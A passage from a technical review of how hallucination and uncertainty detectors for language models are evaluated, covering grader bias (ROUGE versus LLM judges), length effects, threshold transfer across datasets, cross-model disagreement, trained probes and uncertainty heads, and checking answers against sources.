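| Answer | Number of words | Correct verdict | ROUGE-L verdict | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | right | right | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | right | right | 0.3 |
| C | 8 | right | wrong | 0.2 |
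| D | 3 | wrong | wrong | 0.7 |
| E | 5 | wrong | wrong | 0.8 |

With the correct verdicts, the uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1. Word count, used as a detector, has an AUROC of 4/6, or 0.67, because answer C is correct but longer than both errors. With the ROUGE-L verdicts, C counts as an error, which raises the AUROC of word count to 1 and lowers that of the uncertainty score to 5/6, or 0.83.

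Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters. They tested eight uncertainty methods on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. The prompt asked for a brief but complete sentence, so most answers were much longer than their references. They used seven graders:

- three measures of word overlap, including ROUGE-L;
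- two measures that compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text;
- AlignScore, and a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B, that read the question, the reference and the answer.

The ranking of the detectors changed with the grader. Answer length alone, in tokens or characters, was competitive with real detectors under the word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under AlignScore and the prompted judge. Sequence probability, perplexity and the trained probes also shifted considerably in rank.

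To find out which graders were reliable, the researchers had four people rate each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. AlignScore and the prompted judge matched the human ratings best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that accepts any answer containing every word of the reference. This version has no length bias, but a model could pass by listing several guesses, such as "Olympia, Corinth or Athens". The other word-overlap and embedding graders matched the human ratings poorly, partly because the best threshold depended on the dataset and on how wordy the answers were. With some common thresholds, nearly every answer received the same grade.

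The raters judged only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and were told to ignore their own knowledge. A grader can therefore agree with them perfectly and still be wrong wherever the reference is wrong.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability in the first LM-Polygraph study, from 2023. Vashurin and colleagues later graded TriviaQA with AlignScore, so this bias should matter less there. But the evidence on AlignScore is mixed. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked detectors differently from all the other graders they tried. They used its base version with default settings and think adjustments might bring it closer to the rest.

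### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares grading by ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, to grading by GPT-4o-mini. The models answered questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD without passages or solved examples. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets. EigenScore, like effective rank, uses the spread of the model's hidden states.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE → judge | Mistral-7B, ROUGE → judge |
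|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |

When the grading changes from ROUGE to the judge, all five detectors score lower for Mistral, but three of them score slightly or moderately higher for Llama. Effective rank is the best detector for Llama under ROUGE but the second worst of these five under the judge. Semantic entropy is the best for both models under the judge, and its scores change less than those of most of the others.

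The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the researchers divided the difference by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value gives 31%. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, it may be more useful to say that perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

Answer length probably explains part of this. EigenScore and effective rank correlated with length at 0.76 to 0.89, and both did much worse under the judge. Perplexity doesn't fit the pattern. Its correlation with length was −0.42 for Mistral, where it did better under ROUGE than under the judge, and 0.84 for Llama, where it didn't. Unless the researchers reversed the sign of the score in one of these analyses, something besides length must have inflated perplexity's result for Mistral.

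Adding five solved examples to the prompt, which encourages short answers, reduced most of the large gaps. Effective rank for Llama then fell only from 0.707 to 0.678. Perplexity for Mistral still fell from 0.806 to 0.645, so better formatting doesn't remove the problem.

The researchers compared both graders with three human annotators on 200 of Mistral's answers. The annotators agreed with 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" marks and 74% of the judge's. Each grader caught 96% of the answers the annotators considered wrong, so ROUGE's typical mistake was to reject a correct answer. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the graders disagreed, so these results overstate how often either would be wrong on ordinary answers.

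Length also helped detect errors under the judge, as wrong answers tended to be longer. With solved examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.77 and 0.73. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length ranks last under judges. The difference may be because they always asked for a complete sentence, which leaves less room for answers to grow longer when the model is uncertain. Length can therefore be a real sign of error in some set-ups, even if its apparent value in others comes mostly from the grading.

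A detector's result also depends on how the judge treats refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, whereas Tan and colleagues discarded refusals. Counting refusals as hallucinations gives a detector credit for flagging responses such as "I don't know", which the user can already see are not answers.

### Choosing a grader to suit the detector

Since different graders favour different detectors, a researcher could make a method look better by trying several graders and reporting the best result. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could improve a method's ranking. They counted how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three across combinations of model and question-answering dataset, first using an average over several language-model judges, then using the grader and threshold that most favoured that method. The table shows some of the results.

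| Method | In top three, average of judges | In top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Sequence probability | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |

Averaged over all 14 methods, the rate rises from 21% to 38%. The increase shows how much a researcher could gain by choosing the grader after seeing the results, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so. Some of the available graders were clearly unsuitable. Standard versions of BLEU and ROUGE-2, which count matching sequences of words, return zero when an answer or reference is shorter than the sequence they look for. Most references in these datasets have only one or two words, so BLEU, which looks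 for sequences of up to four words, rejects even correct answers to most questions.

Answer length ranks in the top three more often than perplexity does, even when grades are averaged across judges. This agrees with *The Illusion of Progress* and is further evidence that length is sometimes a useful signal by itself.

### The case for judges, and their weaknesses

A judge is preferable to word overlap mainly because it can recognise that "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Olympia" give the same answer. It also returns a verdict directly, so researchers don't have to choose a threshold. The human ratings in both studies support using judges for short factual answers, but they are much weaker evidence for using them on other tasks.

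Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested graders on harder material. One collection, Begin, contains dialogue responses that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a supplied text. Another, HaluEval, includes correct answers to HotpotQA questions alongside false ones generated by ChatGPT. GPT-4o-mini, which the paper calls GPT-4, had the best average agreement with the labels. Its F1, weighted by how common each label is, ranged across five datasets from 0.66 on the HotpotQA questions to 0.84. Random verdicts would score between 0.50 and 0.56.

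Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, did about as well as the judge on Begin, with 0.74 to 0.83, but scored only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two HaluEval sets. A grader's good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it works on another. Two other measures appeared to do well on parts of Begin because they marked every response as a hallucination and most were. On a set where 80% of responses are unfaithful, such a grader is right 80% of the time even though it can't tell faithful responses from unfaithful ones.

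On Begin, the judge had to compare a response with a source text and the conversation so far, which is more like checking a summary against its article than matching a trivia answer to a reference. The figures are therefore a better guide to a judge's reliability on XSum than on TriviaQA, where they probably understate it.

A judge may also change some of its verdicts when it runs again, and a new prompt or a different model may change more of them. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that relying on a single judge can add a standard deviation of up to 0.04 to a detector's AUROC, or about 0.08 either way at 95% confidence. Many published differences between detectors are smaller than that. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging the AUROCs from several combinations of judge and prompt. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than ten adds little benefit.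 All the judging for their experiments cost about 40 dollars.

Averaging the judges' grades removes only the mistakes that differ between judges. If all the judges give higher grades to a certain style of answer, a detector that responds to the same style will still look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues raise this possibility for scores based on a model's stated confidence, and warn against using one model as both the judge and part of the detector. If that model tends to accept a particular falsehood, P(True) will rate the answer as safe and the judge may mark it correct, so the confident error isn't counted. The reference answer in the judge's prompt should make this uncommon, but the risk is still a reason to choose a judge from another model family.

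Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can grade exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests, and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with checkable requirements such as form or length. Judges were poor substitutes for the program on COLLIE, where a text can meet every requirement without resembling the reference. Only the largest judges, with an adapted prompt, ranked detectors in a similar order to the program.

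They also propose two tests that don't involve grading answers. In one, uncertainty should be higher for questions that the supplied text can't answer. In the other, they shuffle some of the words in a passage and check that uncertainty rises with the share of words moved. They combine the results of all the tests using Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players. Each test on one model and dataset counts as a game between two detectors, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning.

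These tests avoid grading mistakes by measuring something different, so a detector may respond strongly to a shuffled passage and still miss a misconception that the model repeats with confidence. Ielanskyi and colleagues also left TruthfulQA out of their ratings because they weren't sure what kind of uncertainty its errors reflect. That is reasonable for a study of uncertainty, but readers can learn little about confident errors from the ratings.

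### Cut-offs that don't carry over

Even with perfect grading, AUROC and PRR don't show where to set the cut-off above which a working system should withhold an answer, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose the right answers on one benchmark score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. On a second benchmark, the right answers score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the wrong ones 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The AUROC is 1 on both. A cut-off of 0.85 separates right from wrong answers on the second benchmark, but catches only one of the three errors on the first.

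Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how far this happens with 19 detectors. They chose cut-offs on 500 questions to catch a target share $r^*$ of the errors, applied them to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and recorded the share $r$ actually caught. The average recall error is the mean gap over a set $R$ of targets between 0 and 1:

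$$\mathrm{ARE} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r^* \in R} |r^* - r|$$

The table gives this error for TriviaQA when the cut-off comes from other TriviaQA questions, from Natural Questions or from the maths problems in GSM8K.

| Detector | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.03, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.06, 0.04, 0.05 |
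| Semantic entropy | 0.04, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.05 |
| Pairwise dissimilarity | 0.04, 0.03, 0.17 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.14 |
| P(True) | 0.04, 0.09, 0.26 | 0.12, 0.16, 0.20 |
| Stated confidence | 0.17, 0.18, 0.28 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.14 |

For Llama, a cut-off for P(True) set on maths problems misses its target on trivia by an average of 26 percentage points. This average includes misses in either direction, so someone who wanted to catch 80% of errors might catch only 54%, or might catch nearly all of them and withhold far more right answers than intended. Only four of the 19 detectors, including semantic entropy and MARS, missed by less than 10 points in every TriviaQA test. Cut-offs for stated confidence are inaccurate even when both sets of questions come from TriviaQA, probably because models tend to state a few round numbers, which leaves few possible cut-offs.

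Recall error is useful only alongside AUROC or PRR, because a detector can have a low recall error without being good. If each answer's score were a random number between 0 and 1, a cut-off of 0.2 would flag about 80% of the errors on any dataset, so the recall error would be almost zero. But the same cut-off would also flag about 80% of the right answers.

Confident errors could cause some of the mismatch between datasets. A cut-off that flags every error except the confident ones would catch 90% of errors on a benchmark where 10% of errors are confident, and 70% where 30% are, even if the scores of right answers are the same on both. Bakman and colleagues didn't separate confident errors from other errors, so their results don't show how much of the mismatch they cause. They recommend choosing the cut-off on questions like those the system will be used for, which requires someone to grade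 a sample of its answers first.

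## What can catch errors that the model's own probabilities miss?

Other models, detectors trained on labelled answers, and checks against source documents can all catch some confident errors. The model's output distribution can look the same for a confident error and a known fact, so these methods use evidence from outside it. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found that comparing a model's answers with those of other models raised the average AUROC on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 0.58 to 0.73 without taking more samples. This comparison misses errors that the models share, and estimates of how often they share them differ widely.

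### Doubt within a model and doubt about the model

Hamidieh and colleagues divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of answers within one model, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether that model is the right one to rely on for the question. Grünefeld and colleagues tied aleatoric uncertainty to questions with several plausible answers, but Hamidieh and colleagues use the term for any spread in a model's answers, including guesses that vary because the model doesn't know.

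Ideally, one would measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing the model with a perfect one. Since nobody has a perfect model, Hamidieh and colleagues use several ordinary models as stand-ins. They take $n$ answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$ from the model under test and $n$ answers $q^{(i)}_1, \dots, q^{(i)}_n$ from each of $m$ other models. A function $s$ rates the similarity in meaning of two answers from 0 to 1. The model's self-similarity $S$ and its cross-model similarity $C$ are the averages

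$$S = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad C = \frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\big(r_k, q^{(i)}_j\big)$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is $1 - S$, the pairwise dissimilarity from earlier sections, and epistemic uncertainty is $S - C$. The total is their sum:

$$(1 - S) + (S - C) = 1 - C$$

Self-similarity cancels out, so the total is simply one minus the cross-model similarity. The table works through three made-up cases.

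| Case | $S$ | $C$ | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats an answer that the others don't give | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| The model's own answers vary | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| All the models repeat the same answer | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A self-consistent error that other models don't make belongs in the first row. Comparing the model only with itself gives an uncertainty of 0.02 in that row, while the total uncertainty is 0.65. If all the models make the error, it belongs in the last row with the facts they all know.

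The second row shows why epistemic uncertainty is a poor detector on its own. When a model is unsure, its low self-similarity lowers $S - C$, so an ordinary wrong guess can look safe. The difference can be negative. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, while the other models always give the first. If similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise, $S$ is 0.52, $C$ is 0.6 and the epistemic uncertainty is −0.08.

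In the main experiments, the comparison set appears to include the model under test, so one fifth of $C$ measures the model's similarity to itself. In the first row, this would lower the total from 0.65 to 0.52.

### Results with an equal number of samples

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks were seven question-answering sets, GSM8K, German-to-English translation from WMT16, and XSum. They used the first 100 prompts from each task. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings of the answers, and used Llama-3-70B to grade the answers against references.

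To keep the comparison fair, both measures use ten samples. Aleatoric uncertainty uses ten from one model, and total uncertainty uses two from each of the five models. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the models | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | Gain of total over aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50% to 65% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
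| HotpotQA | 58% to 71% | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| WMT16, German to English | 91% to 97% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| XSum | about 25% on average | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The HotpotQA result is the most convincing of the four. Total uncertainty did better than aleatoric uncertainty for all five models, by 0.10 to 0.20. The models' accuracy is high for their small size, which suggests that the prompt included the supporting passages, so the gain may not carry over to closed-book HotpotQA.

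The translation result is based on three to nine errors per model. With five errors among 100 translations, an AUROC of 0.87 has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. The WMT16 averages above come from the results for individual models. A separate table in the paper lists the averages as 0.32 and 0.38, which are below chance and inconsistent with the individual results.

The TriviaQA figures also differ within the paper. For Llama, total uncertainty has an AUROC of 0.78 in the main results but 0.87 in a test of sample size that seems to use the same settings. That difference is larger than the average gain of 0.04. Still, total uncertainty outperformed aleatoric uncertainty for every model in both tests.

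In the same test of sample size, taking more samples from one model didn't help much. Going from 5 to 20 samples raised the AUROC of aleatoric uncertainty on TriviaQA by at most 0.06. One sample from each of the five models did better than 20 from one model in every case.

To study confident errors, Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the tasks and kept only the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty. Among these, epistemic uncertainty was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The same pattern appeared within the separate tasks, so it doesn't arise only from pooling tasks where more errors coincide with more disagreement between models. They don't give an AUROC for this group, so it isn't clear how many confident errors a cut-off on epistemic uncertainty would catch.

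The comparison also helped with two commercial models. On SimpleQA, the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to chance.

On one GPU, running five models takes longer than running one, even with the same total number of samples. The TriviaQA run took 392 seconds with five models in turn and 244 seconds with one, mainly because the GPU had to load each model. With five GPUs working in parallel, it took about 78 seconds. In one test of Mistral, adding just one other model helped on every dataset.

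Slightly altered copies of the same model are a poor substitute for different models. Hamidieh and colleagues compared a model with copies whose parameters had random noise added, and the gains were smaller and less consistent than with different models. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of a small model stored with different numbers of bits per parameter. Combining disagreement between the copies with the model's own entropy improved error detection only a little, and changing the order of the answer options helped more. When the lower-precision copy used three bits, one measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.41, because that copy was nearly random and disagreed most with confident answers.

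### Why the gain depends on the number of right answers

When a question has only one right answer, models that know the answer agree, while models that don't can give different wrong answers. Cross-model similarity is then high for right answers and low for wrong ones. This pattern doesn't hold when a question has many good answers, because two models can give different answers and both be right.

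Translation is closer than summarisation to having one right answer, because good translations of a sentence share a meaning. Their embeddings are therefore similar. Embeddings may still miss a wrong name, because two translations that differ only in a name probably have very similar embeddings.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the overlap between the prompts on which each model succeeds. Across datasets, this overlap had a correlation of 0.72 with the AUROC of epistemic uncertainty. That fits the explanation, but a correlation over about ten datasets is weak evidence, and overlap also tends to be high when the models are accurate.

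The gains fit the expected order less well, because XSum gained more than TriviaQA. The gain also depends on how well uncertainty from the model's own samples already detects errors. This aleatoric uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.60 on XSum. Epistemic uncertainty alone follows the expected order, with 0.70 on WMT16, 0.65 on HotpotQA, 0.60 on TriviaQA and 0.53 on XSum.

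On XSum, the gain came mostly from the weaker models. For the two strongest, Llama and Qwen, total uncertainty did slightly worse than aleatoric uncertainty. A good summary from a strong model may disagree with poor summaries from weaker ones and so look uncertain. The grader compared each summary with the reference and required a score above 0.9, so it probably rejected faithful summaries that covered other facts. These results therefore don't show how well the method finds statements that the article doesn't support.

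### Letting a second model read the answer

A second model can also judge the first model's answer without writing one of its own. It reads the question and the answer in a single pass, which takes much less computation than sampling.

Tan and colleagues use this pass to extend the probes that they had tested on self-consistent errors. They train one probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer and another on the hidden states of the second model, the verifier. The final score is a weighted average of the two probe scores:

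$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\,s_{\text{writer}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

They choose the weight $\lambda$ on separate validation questions. Qwen2.5-14B is the verifier for the other models, and Llama-3.1-70B is the verifier for Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the AUROC on self-consistent errors from TriviaQA.

| Model that wrote the answers | Trained on TriviaQA, own probe → with verifier | Trained on SciQ, own probe → with verifier |
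|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 → 0.85 | 0.74 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.77 → 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.85 → 0.93 | 0.79 → 0.88 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.69 → 0.79 |

Adding the verifier helped in every case, including on SciQ, where the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. On TriviaQA, it helped more when the probes had been trained on the other dataset. Llama-3.1-70B was both the grader and the verifier for Qwen2.5-14B, so it might have made some of the same mistakes in both roles. This probably had little effect, because the grader had the reference answers and its grades differed from a human check on only 1 of 300 answers.

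A verifier could help because it differs from the original model or because it knows more. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from SciQ, where the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Llama-3.2-3B's probe scored lower by itself, at 0.813, but combining the two probes gave 0.845. So a smaller verifier can improve detection even if it is less reliable overall. Larger verifiers did better, but adding Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states to theirs helped little. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weight for Qwen2.5-7B's probe was zero. Someone who can run a model that large may prefer to have it answer the question.

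Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a method that needs no labelled answers. They compute the perplexity of the answer using the verifier's token probabilities $p_v$ instead of the writer's:

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p_v(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\right)$$

If the wrong answer "aluminium" from the earlier example is one token with a probability of 0.98 under the writer and 0.05 under the verifier, its perplexity is 1.02 under the writer and 20 under the verifier. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, cross-model perplexity, which is the perplexity under the verifier, had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the writer's own entropy. The improvement was especially large for OLMo-7B with Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier, where AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90.

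On closed-book TriviaQA, the result depended on the pair of models. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama wrote the answers, its own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the verifier raised this to 0.94, but using Qwen2.5-7B lowered it to 0.74. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, its own entropy had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for cross-model perplexity from the larger Llama.

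A verifier may assign an answer low probability because of its wording as well as its content. Models from the same family probably word answers similarly, which would make the Llama pair's results less noisy. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was also more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on closed-book TriviaQA (67% versus 59%). Wording matters little on MMLU because the answer options fix it.

### How many errors do models share?

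Tan and colleagues justify their method with the finding that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The low figure partly reflects the larger model's greater knowledge. It also excludes questions where Llama gave the same wrong answer in all but one sample, so the share of Qwen's self-consistent errors that Llama would make at least once is probably higher.

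Other studies report much more agreement between models that are both wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), this agreement was highest among more accurate models. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

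These figures don't contradict the 9.6%, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose one model makes 100 confident errors. A second model is right on 70 of those questions, makes the same error on 20 and a different error on 10. The second model shares 20% of the first model's errors, yet the two agree on 67% of the 30 questions that both get wrong. The 20% matters more for catching the first model's errors.

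Models are also more likely to agree on a wrong answer when the question is multiple-choice. If there are three wrong options, two models that choose among them at random match a third of the time, and one tempting option can raise this a lot. Open questions allow many more wrong answers, so such matches are less likely. Simhi and colleagues found low overlap between models' errors on known questions, which is consistent with this, though they compared which questions produced errors, not the wrong answers themselves.

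The Colombian law results also show that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model, even when the models still disagree. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so for about 83% of the best model's errors, some other model had the right answer. A vote doesn't identify which model that is. A detector could use the disagreement as a warning, but only if the models disagree less when the best one is right.

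The evidence on newer models is more limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. An exploratory check on 46 questions compared GPT models with three Claude models from 2025 and 2026. For the two smaller Claude models, the same wrong answers recurred more often than chance would explain. Part of the agreement on GPQA comes from a preference for options in certain positions, which wouldn't affect open-ended questions.

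Errors can also be correlated without a shared misconception. Two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance have the same error whatever happens, even if 50% was the best possible estimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Because the errors are in forecasts, this is only weak evidence that the models share factual errors.

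Shared errors put a limit on every method that relies on disagreement. Suppose a share $h$ of one model's confident errors also appears in the other models, with the same cross-model similarity as right answers. Even if the method ranks all the other confident errors above every right answer, the mixture rule from the section on detector losses gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1 - h) \times 1 + h \times 0.5 = 1 - \frac{h}{2}$$

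on confident errors. If 9.6% are shared, the limit is 0.95, and if half are shared, it is 0.75. A trained verifier probe could exceed this limit if the verifier's hidden states differ between the errors and right answers, but sharing the error should make that less likely.

TruthfulQA may already show the effect, since different models are likely to learn the same popular misconceptions. The total uncertainty measure from Hamidieh and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 0.56 on that benchmark, barely above the 0.53 for aleatoric uncertainty. They attribute the small gain to the variety of valid answers, but the results fit either explanation.

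*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models at translating program code, suggests that agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct, but disagreement is a good reason to check it. In one case, a second model's disagreement exposed a wrong translation that the usual checks had accepted.

### Detectors trained on labelled answers

A trained detector can use information from inside the model, but it needs outside labels to learn which patterns go with errors. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five types of confidence score on eight models and found that probes trained on hidden states were the most reliable, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a detector's precision over different levels of recall.

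The probes lost some of this advantage on new data. When they were trained on true and false statements built from one set of facts and tested on statements built from another, they scored 0.15 to 0.31 lower. The false statements were made by swapping names, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". A model would rarely write a statement like that itself, so the test doesn't show whether the probes could catch a model's own confident errors.

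In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) designed a detector called an uncertainty head, which rates each claim in a long answer separately. For each token, it takes in the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens and the model's attention weights, which control how much each earlier token influences the current one. A small neural network combines this information over the whole text, averages the result over each claim's tokens, and outputs the probability that the claim is false. The language model itself stays unchanged.

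The head uses attention weights because hidden states worked less well. In a validation test on biographies, a head using attention and probabilities scored 0.642, compared with 0.582 for one using hidden states alone. Adding hidden states to attention and probabilities lowered the score to 0.589. Shelmanov and colleagues explain that hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic, so the detector quickly overfits the training examples.

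A head for Mistral-7B was trained on English biographies and tested on other topics. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. A random detector's score roughly equals the share of claims that are false.

| Topic | Random detector | Best untrained score | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.291 | 0.496 | 0.660 |
| Cities | 0.205 | 0.368 | 0.487 |
| Movies | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.466 |
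| Books | 0.110 | 0.171 | 0.395 |
| Landmarks | 0.117 | 0.196 | 0.340 |

The head did better than the best untrained score on every topic, so what it learned from biographies is useful for other topics. A head for Gemma 2 9B also transferred from English to other languages, scoring 0.556 on Chinese biographies, compared with 0.444 for the best untrained score. But all these tests asked for factual descriptions, and Shelmanov and colleagues say that translation and summarisation need further testing. Dardini and Calegari's detector failed to transfer between trivia answers and summaries, so these heads may not transfer to other tasks either.

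Running the head adds about 5% to the time needed to generate text and takes 40 megabytes of memory. Most of the effort goes into training it. GPT-4o split the training answers into claims and labelled them, which cost about 100 dollars for 3,300 prompts. The developer has to get new labelled answers for each language model, because a head trained on another model's text did noticeably worse. The developer also needs access to the model's internals, so outside users can't use the method on most commercial models.

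The labels limit what the head can learn. GPT-4o's labels were right about 90% of the time on English claims, but if GPT-4o shares a misconception with the model, it labels that error as true in the training data. The test data was labelled the same way, so such errors wouldn't lower the measured result either. The tests also didn't separate confident errors from uncertain ones, so the gains could come mostly from the uncertain ones. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that a head can't help when training has made a model confident in misinformation.

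### Checking the answer against a source

Checking an answer against documents can catch an error that every available model repeats. A program searches a collection such as an encyclopedia for passages about the question, and a second model judges whether they support the answer. For a long answer, the program first splits the text into claims, then searches for each one.

Checking an answer against retrieved passages doesn't depend on the answering model's confidence. Suppose the search finds a passage with the right fact for 80% of questions, and the checking model reads such passages correctly 90% of the time. The check would then catch 72% of errors, whether the answering model repeated the error in every sample or made it only once. The rate could be lower for confident errors, because a misconception that is common in training text may also be common in the collection being searched.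 For example, a search for the lightest structural metal might return a page that wrongly names aluminium.

A passage that agrees with the model's answer is separate evidence if the model answered from memory. But if the model took its answer from that passage, checking the answer against it shows only that the two match, and would approve errors like those that Zhou and colleagues produced with false passages.

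For some tasks, the prompt includes a source that the output can be checked against. In XSum, the source is an article, so a checking model can look for statements in the summary that the article doesn't support. In translation, COMET Kiwi can rate a translation by using the original sentence, without a reference translation. Dinh and Niehues tested how well its ratings correlate with translation quality, but those correlations don't show how many wrong names or numbers it would find.

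Checking an answer against sources requires no access to the internals of the model that wrote it and no labelled answers from that model. Extending the check to a new subject mainly requires a collection of sources that covers the subject and stays up to date. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, because voting doesn't provide it. That voting did poorly is a reason to try sources, but it doesn't show how much they would help.

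Using search to check only the answers that look uncertain would save time and money, but Hamidieh and colleagues criticise a similar rule that calls on a second model only when the first model's samples disagree moderately. That rule saves computation on answers the model repeats every time, but it also leaves every self-consistent error unchecked.
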